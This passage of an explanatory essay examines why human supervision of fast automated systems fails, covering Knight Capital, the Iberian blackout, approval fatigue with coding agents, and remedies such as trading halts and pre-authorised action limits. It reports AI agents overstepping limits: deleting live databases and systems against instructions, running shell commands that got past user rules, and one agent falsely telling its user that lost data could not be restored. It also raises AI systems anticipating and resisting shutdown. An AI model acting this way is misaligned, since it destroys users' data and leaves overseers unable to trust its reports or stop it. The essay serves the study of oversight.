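Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that marker reached the server, Power Peg started and kept sending small orders, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that would have stopped it. Another part of Knight's system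 recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the server.

The first sign of the fault came at 8:01 a.m., when orders for early trading had reached the faulty server and an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of employees. The emails named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

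When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account the firm used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the holdings came from.

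Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The technicians had the authority to disconnect the system from the market but had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades. Each trade was final once made, just as each storage volume was gone once the agent deleted it. Knight could sell what it had bought, but only at a loss.

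Faster delivery would not have helped, since the emails went out in real time. Nobody recognised them as warnings, so the timeliness gap was still open when the trading ended, more than two hours after the first email. To understand one, a reader would have had to know that Power Peg was a dormant function, that the marker could reactivate it, and that the market would open in an hour.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making the emails part of its monitoring, or by having a second technician check the installation. An automatic limit would not have required anyone to understand the problem. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in the first second.

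### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the continent in over 20 years and the first there set off by rising voltage. The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written by a panel of 49 experts, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report.

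| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 megawatts of generation go with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts near Badajoz disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
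| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Generators disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high. Many of those in Spain had been holding the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that raises or lowers voltage without doing useful work. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and caused more generators to disconnect. The first large loss of generation came 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, the second 19 seconds later, and the third about one second after that.

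In the half hour before the blackout, operators had dealt with two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports to France and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, when voltage was low during the swings. About 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Connecting the rest would have lowered the voltage, but operators switched the reactors by hand and did not have enough time.

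It is unclear how much the operators understood in the final minute. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that the published reports did not document which tools the Spanish control room had. Control rooms commonly use software that recalculates risks every 5 or 10 minutes, so the entire collapse could have happened between two calculations. EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warned that rapid switching can outpace such tools. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both had an interest in how people judged the grid operator.

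The collapse was irreversible by 12:33:19 at the latest, 79 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 22 seconds after the first large loss. According to a section of the final report reproduced in a blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spanish voltage stayed more than 10 percent above its reference level for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation under the rules for classifying incidents, which require 30 seconds.

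Even with a clear warning at 12:32:00, the operators would have had just over a minute to choose and connect the right reactors. An engineering professor quoted by Science Media Centre España considered manual switching too slow for events this fast.

Automatic equipment did not prevent the blackout either. Spain and Portugal had systems that disconnect customers within moments when generation falls short. These worked as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power, which makes frequency fall. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further. Other automatic devices were deliberately slow. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, points out that the transformers that adjust voltage wait before they act, to avoid unnecessary operation, much as the cold store's alarm waits five minutes. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes a passage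 of the final report stating that more *inertia*, the heavy spinning machinery that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with Europe.

Over a longer period, people had plenty of warning. EPRG stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected, and EPRI describes persistent problems with high voltage in Spain. The expert panel found that some conventional power stations had not controlled voltage as the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Spanish regulations had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. The panel recommended changing this and switching the reactors automatically.

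### Where delay was decisive

Two thought experiments help separate the effect of delay from that of other factors. In the first, the people in charge receive every available message instantly, and nothing else changes. In the second, the messages are unchanged, but events happen more slowly.

| Case | With instant messages | With much slower events |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Little change | Possibly prevented |
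| 2003, up to 16:05:57 | Probably prevented | Possibly prevented |
| 2003, after 16:05:57 | No change | Possibly contained |
| Flash crash | Unclear | Probably milder |
| Knight Capital | No change | Much smaller loss |
| Iberian blackout | No change | Probably prevented |

Delay was most clearly decisive in the last minute of the Iberian blackout. Operators could have connected more reactors with ten minutes instead of one, and the panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Delay was just as clearly decisive in the last six minutes of the 2003 blackout, when relays were disconnecting lines faster than anyone could follow. In both cases people were too slow at every step, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

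Delay probably made the flash crash worse, and the recovery after the trading pause is some evidence for this. But the cause of the crash is disputed, so it is hard to say how far prices would have fallen with perfect data.

The earlier part of the 2003 blackout was a failure to pass on information. The operators had an hour between the first major line failure and the last chance to act, which should have been enough. They were late because the software failed silently, the IT staff did not call them, and they dismissed others who did call. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That judgment is fair for the first two hours, and it applies in part to Spain, where people had decided years earlier to have the reactors switched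 by hand.

Knight Capital would still have lost money with a slower server, though less in the same 45 minutes. The firm had not acted on warnings during the hour and a half before the market opened, and its staff saw the trouble soon after trading began. The lack of preparation mattered more than the speed, especially the lack of a rule for when to shut the system down.

Three Mile Island is the weakest case for blaming delay, although its printer is the most literal example of information arriving late. The operators had two hours, but their panel misled them. Physics Today quotes the commission's conclusion that "inappropriate operator action" turned the incident into a serious accident, and that poor training, unclear procedures and the control room's design contributed to that action. With more time, someone might have questioned the valve light, as the senior operator eventually did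 at 6:18, but until then the crew acted promptly on false information.

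## Approving and supervising AI systems under time pressure

The machinery in those five cases acted without human approval. An AI agent can instead wait for a person to approve each action, which closes the timeliness gap by slowing the process to the user's speed. If the storage agent had asked for approval before its first deletion, the company would still have had all 40 volumes at minute 15, when the engineer understood the situation. But waiting protects the volumes only if she checks each request before approving it. If she has fallen into the habit of clicking "approve" within two seconds after 200 harmless requests, the agent starts deleting almost as early as it would without approval.

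### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve an agent's actions beforehand (*in the loop*), watch the agent and be able to interrupt it (*on the loop*), or review its work afterwards (*over the loop*). Someone over the loop usually sets the agent's goals as well. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, while review is practical for large amounts of work but reveals individual harms late.

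Approving every action takes time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each deserves a minute's thought, the user would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on them. Giving each one five seconds instead would save her about three hours, and on most days nothing would go wrong. She also can't choose when the requests arrive.

Watching the agent takes the storage engineer's full attention for as long as it runs, even if she rarely intervenes, and it works only if she recognises mistakes quickly. Suppose she had been watching when the agent deleted the first volume at second 8. If she had needed 10 seconds to see the mistake and 30 to stop the agent, she would have saved 26 volumes. If she had still needed 14 minutes to work out what was happening, she would have saved none. The agent's job includes deleting volumes, so she could not have known from a deletion alone that anything was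 wrong.

Review takes the least time, because the user can choose when to do it and check only a sample. But it helps only if someone can still undo the damage, so the company could recover the storage volumes only if it had kept copies.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person's position in the process also determines what she can see. An engineer who approves a plan to remove broken volumes cannot catch an error in the list of volumes that the agent later draws up.

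*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex work. It recommends combining different forms of supervision according to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable. However, people tend to stop paying attention to a machine that has proved reliable.

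### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, which designers automated partly because they considered human operators unreliable. The designers then left the operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, along with monitoring the machinery and taking over when it failed.

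Taking over requires skills that operators lose when they stop using them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target, as the night manager did with the cold store. An operator who has spent years only monitoring may be a beginner again. She is also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

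An operator also needs a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what was going on. An operator who suddenly has to take over does not have that time. The storage engineer spent 14 minutes investigating, slightly less than these operators took even on a quiet day.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 onwards showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and she asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working, as they did in Ohio 20 years later. A written log does not solve the problem, because operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

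Bainbridge's argument about speed applies directly to AI agents. If a computer decides faster than people can and takes more into account, they cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can judge only whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable, and they have little basis even for that if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate. For people to follow the details, the computer would have to work at their pace and use methods they understand, even if that is inefficient. Checking can also reduce performance. In a study Bainbridge cites, operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

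In her view, the safeguard a process needs depends on how fast it can fail. If the process can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

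Bainbridge's paper is an argument with examples, and the computers she knew followed rules that people had written. Her half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events, whereas users of AI agents often face a constant stream of requests.

### How approval decays

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these users in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They draw on other people's research into automation, psychology and programming, and ran no experiment of their own.

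The decay begins when an agent's user is overloaded. She has her own work to do, and she must also judge each request, keep track of a plan with many steps and foresee what could go wrong. The agent's reasoning, choice of tools and messages to other agents are all relevant to her decision, but they appear faster than she can read them.

She copes by taking shortcuts. People making routine decisions mostly use what psychologists call quick, habitual judgment rather than slow, deliberate reasoning, and they find it hard to switch in the middle of a task. The one dangerous request in a hundred therefore tends to get the same glance as the other 99. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

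Seeing the machine's answer first makes this worse. People who have not yet formed their own view tend to adopt the one they are shown, and automation bias leads them to accept it even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions dermatologists who became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Users always see the agent's choice first when they are asked to approve it.

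Lack of practice worsens the problem over months. Someone who no longer writes code or manages servers herself gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot a bad command, and a newcomer may never acquire it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed all of it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it, and those summaries lead users to check even less.

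The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Research on several kinds of automation supports the claim that people check a machine's work less when it is usually right. The claim that AI agents cause a lasting loss of ability rests more on users' own accounts and on early studies of other activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

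Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, partly because agents may change faster than people can adapt. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise while its plan is already under way. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but reading an explanation takes the same attention that the user has run out of, and a wrong explanation can increase her trust. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, and that training AI on the approvals of inattentive people could lead in the wrong direction.

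Companies could measure some of this decay. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewer has probably stopped checking properly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists agent oversight as one of three things AI companies could report publicly.

### What users of a coding agent do

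Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked users to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so over 40 percent of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This supports the objection that people adapt, at least in part.

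Users who no longer approve actions beforehand have more to correct afterwards, so they might interrupt more often without watching more closely. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not show how many interruptions came early enough to prevent harm. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, enough time to read about 180 words. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

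On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. This reduces how much users need to watch it, but only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain. For example, the storage agent would not have asked about a fault signal it had confidently misread.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The analysis is limited because it covers one company's models, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and Claude classified the actions.

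Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains more direct evidence of how well people check what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to carry out an action. This rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if only 3 percent were bad. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or because people disagree about plans more often than about single commands.

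In a controlled experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

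Anthropic then ran the same commands through the automatic check in its "auto mode", which reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The results below follow from the published totals.

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone blocked 937 commands. Also requiring a tester's approval would have blocked only six more, even though the testers had as much time as they wanted.

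The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain less of the decline. Anthropic was also defending a decision to make auto mode the default. And a check must let harmless commands through as well as catch dangerous ones. Even so, the 13.6 percent figure would have to be very wrong for the supervision to have been effective.

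Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the storage agent's deletions.

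By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either switched off permission requests at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

### What it costs to make agents wait

People have good reason to stop approving every action, because agents otherwise spend most of their time waiting for them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck, and report that employees now spend time building tools to keep track of their agents.

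Two accounts of the study disagree about what its 80 percent figure measures. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that an agent spends 80 percent of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80 percent of delays come from waiting for a person. If Dominguez is right, an agent whose user always answered instantly would finish in a fifth of the time.

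The University of Washington's SyFI TraceLab, a separate collection of 665,453 steps by coding agents, supports the general picture. The time between an agent's answer and the user's next message made up 91.6 percent of total session time. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. TraceLab labels this time "human thinking", though the longest waits must include time when users were away.

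Agents that wait less seem to get more done. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Results did not worsen with less intervention, probably in part because the agent itself had improved.

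Waiting can also cause harm. If a security agent had detected the intruder in the CrowdStrike case and waited the median 1.4 minutes for permission to disconnect the computer, it would have acted almost a minute after he had moved to another one. Bainbridge's rule for failures that take seconds also supports acting without waiting for permission.

Still, an idle agent is not necessarily a problem. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If nobody needs a program until morning, there is no benefit in skipping a check at six in the evening so that the agent can finish by midnight.

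### When agents carry on without an answer

Some systems let agents keep working while a person decides. In the Relic trial described earlier, an agent sometimes settled a question before the human had answered it, so nothing depended on the human's approval any more.

The interface had a pause button, which stopped the team while the person decided. Du and colleagues consider this a practical means of control, but if every important decision needs a pause, the team repeatedly waits for a human. They suggest alternatives, such as waiting only before irreversible actions, slowing down some of the work, or letting another authorised member decide after a deadline. A deadline would help the team keep moving, but it would also let the team go ahead without the person's answer whenever that answer is slow.

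This was a small internal exercise, and Du and colleagues did not report how often agents overtook the human or how long the decisions took. But the exercise shows that a system can formally include a person and still leave them out of decisions.

### When people noticed that something was wrong

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), independent researcher Ting Yan studied what happens when supervision of coding agents fails, reconstructing 30 episodes from public problem reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 16 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. In another nine, the user noticed during the action, and in the remaining five, after the action but before it had further effects.

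Nobody noticed before the action began, but that result is weak evidence because Yan included only episodes that had real consequences. Users who refused a bad request in time would not appear. One person did all the coding, and Yan selected well-documented cases, so the counts cannot show how common such failures are.

Speed was rarely the root cause. In 17 episodes, a safeguard worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered. In five, users relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it, and in another five they did not know the agent could do what it did. In the remaining three, the safeguard was broken. However, Yan did not classify episodes by speed, so the study cannot rule out that speed made some of them worse.

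In the case with the longest delay in noticing, a user had written safety rules that took effect only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. The agent used shell commands instead, and one of them put an invisible character into a file. The user discovered the corruption days later, after it had spread to the backups, so restoring the file restored the damage too. A much slower agent would have done the same harm, because each backup made before the user noticed replaced good data with bad.

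Stopping an agent did not always help either. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. It stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. Of the 30 episodes, users fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight, tried and failed in eight, and did not try in five. The outcome of the other three is unknown.

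Mitchell and colleagues cite a July 2025 case involving Replit's coding agent. According to its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later found that he could. A software-enforced freeze would have blocked the deletion at any speed, so speed was not the cause. The false report made things worse by hiding how much time he had left to recover the data.

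*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The 13 hours measure how long the repair took, not how soon anyone noticed. A slower deletion might have given someone time to step in, but the agent would still have chosen to delete the system. Bollinger and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts and conclude that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

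Like Replit's user, PocketOS relied on an instruction that the agent could ignore. At PocketOS, the deletion also happened too fast for anyone to step in.

Anthropic describes a near miss that began similarly. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. The automatic check caught the commands before they ran, but a person who had been watching for hours might well have missed them.

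### Approving military targets

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's sources said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

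An adult can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, which may be enough time to check one fact but is hardly enough to weigh the evidence that someone is a combatant. If the account is accurate, the officers had the authority to refuse and the system waited for their answer, so the time pressure came from the number of targets and the demand for more, not from the system's speed.

Some military decisions do have to be that fast. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and waiting for a careful human judgment could kill everyone on board. A planned strike on a house seldom has such a deadline. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum time for a decision. More time would not guarantee judgment either if the officer saw only the system's conclusion or knew that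 refusing to approve a strike would count against him.

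## Ways to keep control when the user is late

A user responds in time only if detection, decision and action together take less than the response window. A company can lengthen the window, make the decision in advance, have a faster machine respond, or help the person respond faster. The table applies these remedies to the storage agent, on the assumption that the engineer still needs 14 minutes to work out what is happening and 30 seconds to act.

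| What the company changes | Volumes lost if the run is a mistake | Time to finish if the run is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 2 minutes |
| The agent waits 923 seconds between deletions | 1 | 10 hours |
| The agent deletes one volume, then asks for approval | 1 | 17 minutes |
| A simple program halts the agent after three deletions | 3 | 17 minutes |
| The alarm comes earlier, and the engineer stops the agent before investigating | 20 | 17 minutes |
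| Deleted volumes stay restorable for 24 hours | 0 | 2 minutes |

### Slowing the process

The agent deletes its first volume at second 8, and the engineer's stop command takes effect at second 930. To lose only that volume, the company has to space deletions more than 922 seconds apart, so the job's 39 intervals add up to about 10 hours. The slower pace still limits the loss if the engineer responds later. If the response takes an hour, the company loses four volumes instead of 40. The drawback is that every justified run also takes about 10 hours.

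Stock exchanges avoid most of this drawback by halting trading only when prices move sharply. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the day. Unlike the five-second pause of 2010, a 15-minute halt gives people time to think, and is long enough for an adult to read about 3,500 words.

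Exchanges have had trouble choosing how far prices must fall to trigger a trading halt, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. They introduced halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had lost 22.6 percent in one day. The first halt came in October 1997, when the index was down only 4.5 percent. Prices fell further after trading resumed, and a second halt ended the day early. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10 percent, which was too high to stop share trading on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash, when the index fell about 9 percent. The exchanges adopted the present triggers in 2012.

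The 7 percent trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index fell that far within one second of the market opening. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, because quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. But the group was made up of the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, with advisers from trading firms, so its members were assessing their own rules. Prices might also have steadied without a halt.

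A halt can also bring forward the selling it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a 15-minute halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled a market with and without halts and found that prices became much more volatile as they approached the trigger. Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model.

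In January 2016, China's tight 5 percent trigger halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, advises setting wider triggers in markets where prices normally swing more. He also suggests that regulators look for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone.

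Other research on March 2020 is mixed. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatile prices immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. Four halts in a single crisis are too few to settle the question. Some of the volatility that Chen and colleagues observed near the trigger may also have come from the bad news.

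Pauses in single shares are far more common, so researchers have more cases to study. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq data to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They found that the pauses helped traders work out what a share was worth, but made prices more volatile afterwards.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached the opposite conclusion for Tokyo. Pauses happen on turbulent days, so a simple comparison makes them look harmful. Kasahara and Yamada avoided this problem by using an unusual feature of the Tokyo exchange, which sets its triggers in yen. One share may pause after a move of 1.5 percent, while a similar share at a slightly different price has to move almost 3 percent. This difference has little to do with the day's news, so it helps separate the effect of the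 pause from the effect of the turbulence.

A trading pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by an estimated 31 percent. The median pause lasted three minutes, and about 14 percent of the initial price move reversed before trading resumed, mainly because traders used the time to place new orders against the move. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly in broad downturns, when calm would be most valuable. The study covers the 500 largest companies and mostly concerns pauses at the start of the day. The exchange's parent company supplied the data and published the paper.

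The Tokyo pauses seem to have helped because traders could do something useful during them, as the storage engineer could if her agent stopped. Stopping also has to be safe. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) warns that the financial system may become so dependent on AI systems that shutting them down would cause more disruption than leaving them on. He adds that these AI systems may anticipate attempts to shut them down and adapt.

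### Trading delays and batch auctions

Some exchanges slow trading all the time, but only by a few milliseconds. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes a Toronto exchange, TSX Alpha, that in 2015 began to hold certain orders for a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. In 2018 the American exchange operator Cboe asked for permission to impose a delay of 3 to 4 milliseconds. Such a delay can give a firm's algorithm time to cancel an outdated offer before a faster algorithm accepts it. It is too short for a person to react, since people need more than 50 times as long just to press a button.

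Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions for the same kind of race. The exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and then fill them together at a single price. An order that arrived 5 microseconds before another would gain nothing, so firms would have less reason to spend money on speed. Auctions could therefore remove much of the cost of trading races, but a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react.

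Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions about every five seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) examined a change of this kind and found a substantial increase in adverse selection, the losses traders suffer by dealing with someone better informed. A fall in other trading costs partly offset the increase. The TRADE reports that Citadel Securities found lower costs and steadier prices in Taiwan after the change. Citadel Securities has a stake in the answer because it is a market maker, a firm that earns money by constantly offering to buy and sell.

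Whichever design is better for investors, the choice matters little to someone supervising an algorithm, because they can't do much even in five seconds. An auction can remove the speed gap between two algorithms while barely changing the gap between each algorithm and its owner.

### Deciding in advance

Much of a user's delay comes from deciding what to do, and she can make some of those decisions in advance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person define an *action envelope* for a machine that has to act quickly. The envelope sets pre-authorised limits on which actions the machine may take by itself and how far it may go. People check the actions inside the envelope afterwards. Actions outside it wait for approval, and if an action can't wait, the machine may not take it.

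Ghanem sorts actions by five criteria:

- how much harm a wrong action would do
- whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it
- how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs to review it
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could influence what the machine sees or tamper with the machine itself.

Ghanem considers the second the most important. For example, a security program may block a suspicious source of traffic on its own if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a working server only if somebody has tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Any change to the envelope requires a human decision.

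The storage agent's deletions can wait for approval, because nobody needs a broken volume to be gone within two minutes. The third criterion seems to rule out approval, with a ratio of 125 seconds to 840, or about 0.15, but the time is short only because the agent works fast. In the CrowdStrike case, the deadline was real because the intruder reached other computers in 27 seconds. Before concluding that people are too slow to approve an action, a company should ask whether the action is urgent.

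Suppose the company lets the agent delete one volume and then requires approval for the rest. The request reaches the engineer at second 8. She needs 14 minutes to check it and 30 seconds to release the agent, which finishes in another two minutes. The company risks one volume, as it does with the slowed agent, but when the deletions are justified, the run takes 17 minutes instead of 10 hours. The slowed agent does better only when nobody answers, because it finishes by morning while the other agent is still waiting for approval.

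If the agent asked for approval on every run, approval fatigue would soon make the engineer review requests less carefully. The company could instead require approval only above a limit that covers most runs. If most runs involve three volumes or fewer, a limit of three means the agent won't interrupt the engineer on most days, and a mistaken run without approval can lose at most three volumes.

A limit can fail because it applies to the wrong quantity. If ten agents may each delete four volumes, together they can delete 40 without any agent exceeding its limit, so the company also needs a limit on the total. A limit also has to stop the process automatically. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but nothing halted trading when the account exceeded it. PocketOS had no automatic limit, only a written instruction. Nobody has yet tested Ghanem's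 proposed framework as a whole, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low or high harm.

Central banks face a similar problem on a larger scale. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes how banks respond to a shock by either staying in the market or selling their risky assets and hoarding cash. If there is going to be a crisis, the first bank to sell gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. AI systems that manage banks' money would make this decision and act on it quickly, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

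Central banks usually decide case by case whether and how to lend in a crisis, which may take too long. Danielsson and Uthemann propose facilities that would automatically lend cash or securities to banks, and perhaps to other large financial firms, once market indicators reach levels fixed in advance. Borrowers would have to provide collateral, which the central bank would value at less than its market price. This would protect the central bank from losses and make firms less tempted to take risks because they expect a rescue.

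Such a commitment could help even if the central bank never has to lend. An AI system has less reason to sell first if it expects immediate support for the market than if it expects officials to deliberate while prices collapse. The support for this argument is theoretical, and includes a game-theoretic model in Danielsson (2024) in which the authorities' preparedness affects how likely a crisis is. No central bank has yet tested such a facility against a run by AI systems.

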